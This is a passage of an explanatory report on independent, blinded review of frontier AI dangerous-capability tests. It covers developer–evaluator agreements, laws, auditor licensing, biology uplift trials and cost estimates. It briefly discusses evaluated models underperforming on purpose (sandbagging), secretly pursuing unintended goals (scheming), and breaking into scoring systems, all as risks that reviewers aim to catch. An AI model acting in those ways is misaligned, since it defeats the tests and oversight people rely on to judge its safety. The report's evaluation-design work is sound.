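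Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report. Its right to redact is narrower under the terms it announced in October, according to *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood" with Employee-Level Access* (Syzov, 2026, in Ukrainian). Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

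Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks that arrangements like this can't work, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges suspects that METR would often have to do the same under such rules.

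The published reviews suggest that METR doesn't simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, but they don't answer the point about authority. METR agreed each time that the current risk was low, so Anthropic lost little by letting it criticise the reasoning. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a finished model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic disagreed.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

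In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, on 16 November 2026, OpenAI named its first four "embedded" assessors, outside reviewers who work inside the company. They are METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. They will mostly look at alignment and safeguards, so their work overlaps only partly with dangerous capability testing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why external evaluators want to work inside the company. In the past, they tested the final version of a model shortly before release. But some of the worst risks may arise much earlier, while the company is training the model or using it internally, and these risks depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

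Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Transluce has six weeks from early December. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

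OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information from its report. If the removals affect the conclusions, Transluce can say so. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least one body outside the company's management can check whether OpenAI removed trade secrets or embarrassing findings.

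Under the agreement, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. If OpenAI's most capable model stays internal, the public will learn nothing about it from this pilot.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

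That last rule protects readers from gossip. But it also gives the company some control over the evidence insiders are best placed to provide, such as an account of how the company reached a safety decision.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, since nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also doubts whether Goodfire's part counts as outside assessment, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. This looks more like contract work, which may make the models safer, but the public would learn less from it than from a report written for outsiders.

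### Are government institutes more independent?

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it may still need the developer's permission to test a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is too little time for a test that needs new tasks, repeated runs and repairs to a broken environment. The most likely error is that testers miss a dangerous ability, and public funding doesn't correct that.

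Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure. They add the practical conditions that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and that their institution must last long enough to continue the work.

By this definition, some government institutes have little independence even from one another. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud and phishing tasks for one test but has no documented role in running a model. An institute that writes tasks but doesn't control the test can't repeat it when a result looks wrong.

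Governments also have a stake in the results. A government that sees AI as a race with other countries may not welcome a finding that delays its leading company. An institute with secure funding and a legal right of access would be better protected from pressure than one that depends on the goodwill of ministers and developers.

### What does the law require?

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to testing by their own staff. A company can skip the outside tests if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if the company searched early and found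 nobody qualified.

The code also says that evaluators should have "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock and colleagues object that it never specifies what this means in practice. They suggest a concrete level of access for each of the code's three standards ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes). At the lowest level, evaluators can only question the model and read its answers. At the middle level, they can also see some of its internal workings and get substantial information about how the developer built and tested it. At the highest level, they can examine its internals fully and retrain it. A developer could give evaluators only the lowest level of access to a model much more capable than its predecessor and still claim to have followed the code, though Charnock and colleagues would reserve that level for minor updates and low-risk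 models.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, follows California's approach closely and takes effect in January 2027.

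None of these rules requires blinded review. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge still lets the company negotiate the terms of that work.

### Would licensed auditors do better?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing these private agreements with a profession of auditors. Auditors would see confidential material, check a company's safety claims against it and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They would examine the whole organisation, including its security and internal use of models, and choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's.

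The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all leading developers. The second, for the few most advanced companies, gives auditors deeper access and relies less on what the company says. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the technical means for the top two levels don't exist yet.

To keep auditors honest, the plan requires them to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. An accreditation programme would license them. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee the programme and could withdraw an auditor's licence. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals.

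Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Suppose a model is so close to a threshold that any competent auditor has a 50% chance of placing it below. A company that must accept the first auditor has a 50% chance of getting that result. If it can privately consult three auditors who judge independently, the chance that at least one places the model below the threshold rises to 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The auditors in this example are all honest, and blinding them would not change these odds.

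One objection is that licensing didn't prevent failures in financial auditing. Enron's auditor was one of the largest licensed firms in the world, and Enron paid its fees. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also worry that audits could become box-ticking or fall behind changes in the technology. Several of Brundage's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which could all gain from a larger role for outside assessors.

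Audits create risks for the companies too. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn to bypass a model's safeguards. Preparing for evaluators also takes safety staff away from other work. Companies could limit these risks with on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and logs of what each visitor opened, which are common in other industries. Small auditing firms may find such rules expensive, and a licence that only large consultancies could afford would exclude some of the people who know most about testing AI.

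The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other inspectors to repeat some measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

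The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the central fund achieved alone. Its checks also worked because an inspector could return to the same chimney and measure it again. Similarly, an AI regulator could pay a second team to rerun a sample of an auditor's tests. The second team could also repeat the calculation behind a judgement such as whether research is moving 1.97 or 2 times as fast as before, but it would have no measured true value to compare with the auditor's answer.

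## What can be hidden from someone who reviews an AI test?

Someone who reviews an AI test doesn't always need to know whose model produced the result, whereas the auditors in Gujarat knew whose chimney they were measuring. Five facts could sway the reviewer: the developer's name, the model version, the study group that a piece of work came from, the threshold, and what will happen after each possible verdict. Some are much easier to hide than others, depending on what the reviewer has to read.

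| What to hide | Question sets | Agent transcripts | Uplift trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Easy for multiple choice, harder for long answers | Hard, because style and tools give clues | Easy for laboratory samples, harder for written plans |
| Model version | Possible if several versions answer | Possible if other versions are in the pile | Usually possible |
| Study group | Matters only if people's answers are in the pile | Usually no groups to hide | Easy for samples, only partly possible for plans |
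| Threshold | The test's pass mark, but not the general threshold | The same | The same |
| Consequence | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Developers publish their general thresholds, so any expert in the field knows roughly what worries them. An organiser can still hide the pass mark for a particular test and the running total from reviewers. Outsiders have good reason to want the pass mark published in advance, but that would reveal it to the reviewers. The developer could instead leave a sealed, dated copy with an outside body and publish it after the grading.

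The consequence of the marks is harder to hide, because anyone who grades plans for a biological attack can guess that high marks count against a model. But if only a third of the plans involve the new model and the rest involve models already on sale, graders can't tell which marks could delay its release.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The fullest published example of blinding in an uplift trial is probably *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, with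 AI tools blocked.

Participants received goals but no instructions. For example, they had to keep human cells alive through three rounds of transfer to fresh containers, and choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

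Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. Active Site points out in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing such a result.

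The results on individual tasks hint at a modest benefit from AI. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times (0.74 to 2.62).

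| Who | Did they know the groups? | What kept them from knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Yes | Nothing could |
| Two sample couriers | Yes | Nothing, but they had no part in design, measurement or analysis |
| Staff who measured the samples | No | Coded samples, with both groups mixed in each batch |
| Investigators and data analysts | No | A database that concealed the assignments |
| A committee of three | No | They saw only attendance logs and completion times |

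The committee had a much narrower job than the committees that classify heart attacks. It decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. It didn't judge any laboratory work, where most measurements were made with instruments, including a cell counter and a DNA sequencer.

Although instruments took the measurements, blinding still guarded against bias in the decisions people made about them. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production from 100 billion copies of the virus's genome per millilitre to 20 billion, because they had supplied too little DNA for participants to reach the original figure. If they had known which group each sample came from, they could have chosen a pass mark that gave the result they wanted. They made the change before they learned the groups, so it is much easier to trust.

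The difference in cell culture success was statistically significant only among the 128 participants the committee kept (80% against 63%). Readers would have reason to doubt that finding if the committee had known which participants had used AI.

Blinding was probably weakest in the laboratory, where the two groups worked in separate spaces with safety officers present. Anyone who saw both groups could have guessed which was which. The trial also wasn't fully independent of AI developers, because their association, the Frontier Model Forum, helped pay for it and had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues state, however, that funders had no authority over the design.

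### How other trials marked their results

A second trial from February 2026 found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. AI models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

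Most of these problems had an answer key, so a grader's opinion hardly mattered. The researchers who collected the answers didn't have the keys to the unpublished questions and didn't see results until they had finished. Biased grading therefore can't explain much of the gap between this trial and Active Site's. The gap is more likely due to answering a question about cell culture being easier than keeping cells alive.

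One long virology problem did need a rubric, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether its graders knew which group each answer came from. They do report that someone mistakenly left a section out of the instructions for human participants. Three of the ten marking criteria depended on that section, so the researchers scored people on seven criteria and AI models on ten. A blinded grader would have applied the same mismatched rubric.

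The smallest trial shows how staff can affect a result before anyone measures it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Three of the five who had ChatGPT succeeded on their first attempt, as did one of the five without it. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by weight, confirmed the results. But experts helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another prompt, and they could see who was using ChatGPT. If they helped one group slightly more, the spectrometer would have accurately recorded any extra successes without revealing the unequal help. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend outcomes that depend as little as possible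 on an observer's judgement, such as the density of a culture or the time taken.

Researchers can't let participants carry out an attack, so a trial of attack planning must rely on experts' opinions. Gupta and colleagues, whose blinded grading came up earlier, recruited 67 experts to judge chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans from 527 participants. They found material uplift only in the radiological plans. Amazon then changed its model's training and content filters, and the model no longer crossed the study's thresholds on a second test.

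Even in that study, some features made blinding difficult. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and improved it with the model on the second. An expert who received both versions could easily guess which was which, so they should go to different people. The experts also rated whether the model's teaching had reached the level of an experienced lecturer with a PhD, so they knew that the participant had a model.

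Two 2024 studies, both of models now far out of date, established the practice of comparing written plans. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 50 biology experts and 50 students worked with or without GPT-4, and the company found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested teams for the American research institute RAND in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024). According to the summary by Gupta and colleagues, there were 15 teams, the models dated from summer 2023, and the plans of teams with a model weren't significantly more or less viable than those of teams without one.

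*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains 33 guidelines intended to make practice more consistent. It recommends that researchers report who was blinded in each role, remove identifying data from participants' work, shuffle its order, and use separate graders who don't know which group each participant was in.

None of these steps helps if the comparison group is also exposed to AI. McCaslin and colleagues warn that its members may use a chatbot after hours, talk to participants who have one, or come across AI-written text in ordinary search results. Active Site blocked AI tools and messaging on its study devices, and only four of the 76 people in its internet group later reported using AI for the study. Leaving those four out didn't change the conclusions.

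### When the writing gives the group away

Participants' writing can reveal which group they were in. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI models averaged about 92 words per free-text response, compared with 41 for people without, and used more step-by-step lists. A grader who had seen a few dozen responses could probably start guessing which group each one came from.

Imperfect blinding can still remove much of the bias. Suppose a grader takes 10 points off any plan they think involved a model. If the grader knows which plans did, the measured gap between the groups shrinks by 10 points. If the grader guesses correctly 60% of the time, they take points off 60% of the plans that involved a model and 40% of those that didn't, so the gap shrinks by 10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 points. If they guess correctly 90% of the time, the gap shrinks by 8 points, so blinding removes only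 2 of the 10 points of bias.

Organisers can measure how well graders can tell which plans were written with a model by asking them to guess after marking each plan. Graders can also use the quality of a plan as a clue. Suppose 30% of people with a model succeed and 10% of people without one do. A grader who guesses "model" for every success and "no model" for every failure will be right about 30% of the first group and 90% of the second. If the groups are the same size, that is 60% overall, even if the writing style contains no clues. Organisers should therefore compare guesses among plans with the same mark, or ask separate readers to guess from short passages that don't show how good the plan is.

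The simplest way to reduce the leak is to give every participant the same form, with fixed headings and a word limit for each. Participants may have to leave out some detail. An AI model could instead rewrite all the plans in one style, but it might correct a fatal mistake without flagging it, or introduce a new one, so an expert would have to compare a sample of the rewritten plans with the originals.

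### Clues and context in agent transcripts

Deleting a model's name from a transcript does little to hide which model produced it if the reviewer knows that every transcript comes from the model under test. The organiser therefore has to mix in transcripts from other models.

The transcripts will still contain clues to which model produced them. A log may include the names of the developer's own tools, such as OpenAI's Codex, or be in a format that only one company uses. Software can replace the names and convert every log to the same layout, but a security expert who works with these models every day might recognise one by how it approaches a problem. The organiser could hide more by running every model with identical tools, but that would be a mistake if it made the new model perform worse and so look safer. It is better to give each model its best setup and convert the records afterwards.

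Redaction can also remove information a reviewer needs. If a model downloads a file that contains the answer, the reviewer has to know whether the instructions allowed internet use, so the instructions must stay. The model's reasoning should stay too, even if its style could hint at which model it is, because it may be the only evidence that the model was underperforming on purpose. The date the model's training data ended is harder to share. A reviewer would want it to decide whether the model worked out an attack or remembered it from training, but the date could identify the model.

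A two-step review would keep most of the benefit. The reviewer first gives a verdict without the revealing facts and locks it, as the radiologists did with Ana's scans. The organiser then supplies the missing context, and the reviewer records a second verdict beside the first. Context can help, as it did for the radiologists in the INTEGRATE trial. Readers would also see if the second verdicts favoured the developer only when the transcript came from its own model.

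### Who may read the material, and who runs the test?

A detailed plan for a biological attack is dangerous to share, which limits who can review it. Qualified reviewers may know one another, and they may have heard which company is running a study. They will also know whose model is being tested if they have to read the plans in a secure room at the developer's office, so a government institute or another neutral body would be a better host.

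Some tests use a harmless substitute, such as proinsulin or a harmless virus, so the person measuring the result learns nothing dangerous. When the outcome is a plan, different experts could each read one stage, such as production or delivery. Gupta and colleagues had experts score each stage separately, but they also asked for the chance that the whole attack would succeed, which someone can estimate only by reading the whole plan.

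Automated grading would reduce the number of people who need access. Early results in RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* suggest that an AI grader can match human experts when both use the same rubric, but the researchers want a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions. AI graders would bring the problems described earlier, such as refusing to read some answers and favouring answers from their own model family.

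The people who elicit a model's capabilities choose its tools, adjust its prompts and notice when it is stuck, so they need to know exactly which model they have. Blinding them would weaken the test, but the organiser can separate their work from the judging, as Active Site did with its couriers.

Separation doesn't stop a team from making a half-hearted attempt at elicitation. An outside expert who knows the model should check the prompts, tools and budget, and this expert can't be blinded either. The elicitation team shouldn't learn the reviewers' verdicts while it can still rerun tasks, or it could rerun them until it got a result it liked.

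### A design for an agent test

No published test seems to combine all of these measures. The following design is a proposal, with invented numbers. A developer wants to know whether its new model can break into simulated company networks. The model attempts each of 100 tasks twice.

1. The developer writes a charter before the test. It covers what counts as success, cheating, a refusal or a broken run, and sets a pass mark of 55%. An outside coordinator keeps a dated copy and doesn't show the reviewers the pass mark.
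2. Engineers who know the new model run it with the best setup they can find. The coordinator runs the previous version and a rival's model on the same tasks. Every run gets a number when it starts, so nobody can quietly drop one.
3. A scoring program reports 120 successes and 80 failures for the new model, and flags 20 of the successes as suspicious. The coordinator selects all 20, along with a random 60 of the other successes and 30 of the failures. The coordinator then adds 110 runs from the other two models, in as similar a mix as possible.
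4. The coordinator converts all 220 records to one layout and removes model names, dates and the program's verdicts, but keeps the task instructions and the model's reasoning.
5. Two outside security experts read every record separately. They decide whether the run was valid and whether the model did the task, then lock their verdicts. A third expert settles disagreements. All three also note any dangerous act outside the task, such as breaking into the scoring system.
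6. The experts guess which records came from the new model. They can then ask for context that the coordinator removed, and record a second verdict.
7. If the experts overturn any run in a category that the coordinator only sampled, they read the rest of that category, again mixed with runs from other models.
8. The coordinator reruns tasks that failed because of a broken environment. The developer publishes the program's score and the scores from both sets of verdicts.

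Suppose the experts reject 14 of the flagged successes and 3 of the 60 others. They then read the remaining 40 successes and reject 2 more, which leaves 101. They also find that a broken environment caused 2 of the 30 failures they read first and 3 of the other 50. The coordinator repeats those 5 runs and the model succeeds in 3, so its final score is 104 out of 200, or 52%.

The program's score of 60% was above the 55% pass mark, but the reviewed score was below it. The experts rejected 19 runs, and accepting six of them would have raised the score to the pass mark. An expert who knew the pass mark and cared about the outcome would have had many chances to push the score to either side of it.

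The guesses show how well the blinding worked. An expert guessing at random would get about 110 of the 220 right, and would have less than a 5% chance of getting at least 123. A score of 180 would mean that the coordinator had hidden very little.

### A design for an uplift trial

This design is also a proposal and builds on Active Site's trial. It uses one harmless laboratory task and one written plan. One group has only the internet, another has the internet and an older public model, and the third has the internet and the new model.

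The older model partly makes up for the lack of a placebo. Participants know whether they have an AI model, but they don't need to know which one. Comparing the two models would then avoid most of the reputation effects that Morabito and colleagues found. It would also show what the new model adds to the help people can already get.

The trial needs many more people than Active Site recruited. With a similar one-sided test at the usual 5% level, it would need roughly 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one in cell culture (69% against 55%). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a 0.5% level for new causal claims, which would require nearly 300 in each group. A stricter level makes a false alarm less likely, but unless the trial grows, it also makes the researchers more likely to miss a dangerous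 model, so the 5% level may be the wiser choice for a safety test.

1. An outside statistician assigns 480 people at random and keeps the list. The researchers register the success criteria and the analysis plan in advance.
2. Both AI groups use the same plain chat window with no company name. The model has instructions not to identify itself, and participants guess which model they had at the end.
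3. Laboratory supervisors know the groups because they can see the screens. They may help only with safety, and they log everything they tell a participant.
4. Two couriers collect coded samples and mix the groups in each batch. Technicians who never enter the participants' rooms measure the samples with instruments.
5. Participants write their plans on a form with fixed headings and word limits. A coordinator removes any mention of an AI model.
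6. Two experts mark each plan separately at a neutral site, and a third settles large differences. They then guess the group, and the coordinator compares guesses among plans with equal marks.
7. The analysts write and test their code on data with the group labels shuffled. They can correct a faulty criterion, as Active Site did, only until the statistician reveals the groups.
8. The researchers publish results for everyone assigned to a group, followed by results for those who attended enough sessions. A blinded committee decides who belongs in the second analysis.

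One person outside the research team has to see the chats and which group each participant is in throughout the trial. If the new model starts giving a participant truly dangerous instructions, that person needs to know at once which model gave them and must be able to stop the trial.

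## What would blinded review cost in money and time?

A blinded review of one AI test might cost less than $20,000 or more than $1 million, depending mainly on how many transcripts experts read and how long each one takes. Drug companies already pay sums like these for central review. AI developers would probably find the time harder to spare than the money, because they often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

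### What drug trials pay

Central review of scans can cost up to $4 million to $5 million in a large cancer trial, according to *Model free audit methodology for bias evaluation of tumour progression in oncology* (Stone, Macpherson and colleagues, 2015). Most of that team worked for AstraZeneca, which pays for such reviews. In 2012, a consultant, Cynthia Dinella, gave the FDA's cancer advisers a lower estimate of $4,500 to $7,500 per patient, or $1 million to $3 million per trial (BioWorld's *ODAC looks at sample audit to lighten load of PFS trials*).

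Committees that classify heart attacks and strokes can be expensive too. In ADVANCE, a large diabetes trial, the committee probably cost more than $1 million, according to *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results*. Most of the money went on collecting extra hospital records, translating documents, paying the committee's doctors and coordination. The committee's review didn't change the trial's main findings. It rejected a few of the events that hospitals had reported, which slightly reduced the trial's statistical power.

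*Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* gives an average cost of about £2,300 for each decision that reviewers changed, such as from "stroke" to "no stroke". In two of the nine trials behind that figure, the total came to more than £100,000. The paper concludes that checking outcomes centrally rarely affects a stroke trial's result, but may be important when blinding has failed or is hard to ensure.

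Cost per changed decision understates the value of review because it leaves out the benefit of confirming that the original decisions were right. The second review of the RECORD trial hardly changed the results, but it still gave the FDA more confidence in them. But Held (2018) points out in *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* that researchers have done little to compare different ways of running adjudication committees, so some trials may be spending more on review than they need to.

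Published figures for delay are harder to find than figures for money. Lian and colleagues warn that slow delivery or reading of scans can delay a trial's results and reduce its statistical power. In most of the large Merck trials that Goldmacher and colleagues studied, a central reader checked each progression soon after the local doctor reported it. An AI developer could also shorten the wait by sending transcripts to reviewers as each run finishes.

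### Checking a sample first

Reading only half of the patients' scans saves about a quarter of the cost of central review. Stone and colleagues explain that collecting scans costs about as much as reading them, and the sponsor has to collect everyone's scans in case it needs a full review later. Reviewing a sample should save more in an AI test, because the testers' software has already stored every transcript. Reading a fifth of the transcripts would cost little more than a fifth as much as a full review.

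The sponsor then needs a rule for deciding whether the sample is reassuring enough. Amit, Mannino and colleagues (2011), in *Blinded independent central review of progression in cancer clinical trials*, studied 27 trials and found that the total number of disagreements mattered less than whether they differed between the treatment groups. A doctor who favours a new drug may report progression too early in the comparison group and too late in the treated group. Their method therefore calculates two rates for each group:

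- The early discrepancy rate is the number of patients whose local doctor reported progression earlier than the central readers did, divided by all the progressions that local doctors reported.
- The late discrepancy rate is the number of patients whose local doctor reported progression later than the central readers did, divided by all the disagreements about timing.

The following sample is invented.

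| | Comparison group | Treated group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressions reported by local doctors | 50 | 50 | |
| Local doctor earlier than central readers | 30 | 20 | |
| Local doctor later than central readers | 10 | 20 | |
| Early discrepancy rate | 30 ÷ 50 = 60% | 20 ÷ 50 = 40% | −20 points |
| Late discrepancy rate | 10 ÷ 40 = 25% | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | +25 points |

The local doctors' errors shift both rates in the new drug's favour, but the totals don't show this bias because each group has 40 disagreements.

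Amit presented a simple rule at a 2009 conference (slides collected in Sargent 2009, *Blinded Independent Central Review of PFS Endpoints*). The sponsor accepts the local readings if the difference between the groups is close to zero, and considers a full review if it exceeds 10 percentage points. In simulations with samples of about 80 progressions, the rule detected real bias 81% to 83% of the time and cleared 81% to 87% of unbiased trials. The sponsor would therefore pay for an unnecessary full review in roughly one unbiased trial in six. Amit later replaced the fixed 10-point limit with one that depends on the trial's design.

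Dodd's team instead estimated the hazard ratio that a full central review would have found. Suppose the local hazard ratio is 0.60 for the whole trial. Within the sample, it is 0.50 on the local readings and 0.55 on the central ones, or 1.1 times as high. Applying the same correction to the whole trial gives 0.60 × 1.1 = 0.66. The real method also adjusts the size of the correction according to how strongly the local and central results are correlated, and calculates a margin of error.

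If that margin includes the possibility that the drug has no worthwhile effect, the central readers then read everyone's scans. This gives the sponsor two chances to pass, first on the sample and then on the full review, so the method uses a stricter standard for each test to keep the overall risk of a false positive the same.

Dodd's team tried this on E2100, a breast cancer trial that already had a full central review. They drew 1,000 random samples, each containing a fifth of the patients, and 89% of the samples confirmed that the drug had an effect. Only 50% confirmed that it delayed progression by at least two months, compared with 91% of samples containing half the patients. A small sample may therefore show that a drug works without showing that it works well enough to matter. *An audit strategy for time-to-event outcomes measured with error* (Dodd, Korn and colleagues, 2013) later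 examined five trials. In a trial with 722 patients and a large effect, the audit needed to check 28% of the data on average.

The FDA compared the two methods on 26 completed trials and found sampling feasible, according to Dodd's slides. In one trial of carcinoid tumours, the comparison of discrepancy rates repeatedly failed to detect bias it should have found.

Stone and colleagues propose a third method, which treats the local readings as too biased to use unless the sample shows otherwise. In their main example, the bias is unacceptable if the central hazard ratio for the whole trial is at least 1.25 times the local one. With a sample of 200 out of 500 patients, the sponsor can skip the full review only if the central hazard ratio in the sample is less than 1.08 times the local one. If the local and central results for the whole trial were identical, the trial would pass this test 76%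 of the time. Its chance of passing would be 47% with a sample of 100 and 96% with a sample of 300.

They also suggest allowing more bias when the drug's effect is large. A drug with a local hazard ratio of 0.5 would keep two-thirds of its apparent benefit even if the central ratio were 1.33 times as high. A drug with a local ratio of 0.9 would keep that share only if the central ratio were no more than 1.04 times as high.

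An uplift trial has two groups, so it could use Amit's comparison. If blinded experts changed many more failures to successes in the group with the AI model than in the other group, the original graders were probably making the model look safer than it was. Most capability tests have no second group, so Dodd's approach suits them better.

Suppose a program scores 500 runs and reports a success rate of 54%, and the developer's threshold is 50%. Experts read a random 100 runs and reject five of the successes. The best estimate of the true score is then 49%, but with a sample this small it could plausibly be from about 43% to 52%. Because that range includes the threshold, the experts would have to read the rest. If the program had reported 75%, the same five corrections would leave the score far above the threshold, and the experts could stop.

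Drug companies can skip the check when the local readings show no benefit, because there is no benefit to confirm. An AI developer can't do the same, because a low score lets it release a model with fewer safeguards, so its sample has to include tests the model appeared to fail.

### What outside work on AI has cost

An external review of one safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, took about four person-months. Google DeepMind had published the safety case to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, which six people worked on for about one day a week over three months. That is roughly 620 hours, which would cost about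 $93,000 at $150 an hour.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers spent some of their time working out things the company could have told them, such as how the model might cause harm and what to count as "severe". With closer contact, they could have asked for the missing information early and waited for it before continuing. But the four person-months covered only one round of comments, and further rounds would have added to the total.

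The review found serious gaps in the safety case. One step was that a model would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues countered that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without anyone hiding anything. They also judged that Google DeepMind's tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacked such stealth in real use. Like METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, this one wasn't blinded.

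Uplift trials cost far more. Active Site's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a researcher who helped run it and wrote about it on METR's website. A team of four worked on the trial for more than a year. The total covers everything from designing the tasks to running the laboratory, so blinding can account for only part of it.

The researcher thinks finding good staff, especially people who can organise a trial, is a bigger obstacle than cost. Developing a leading set of biology questions can cost as much as a trial. According to the account, LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing a second model in the same trial is fairly easy.

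Time is harder to find than money, because companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. The researcher therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. This works only if a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once it has published the model for anyone to download.

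### An estimate for 500 transcripts

Suppose two experts each review 500 transcripts at 30 minutes per transcript, and a third expert reviews the 20% on which they disagree. The first two need 500 hours in total and the third needs 50. At $150 an hour, those 550 hours cost $82,500. Reviewing a random fifth of the transcripts would take 110 hours and cost $16,500.

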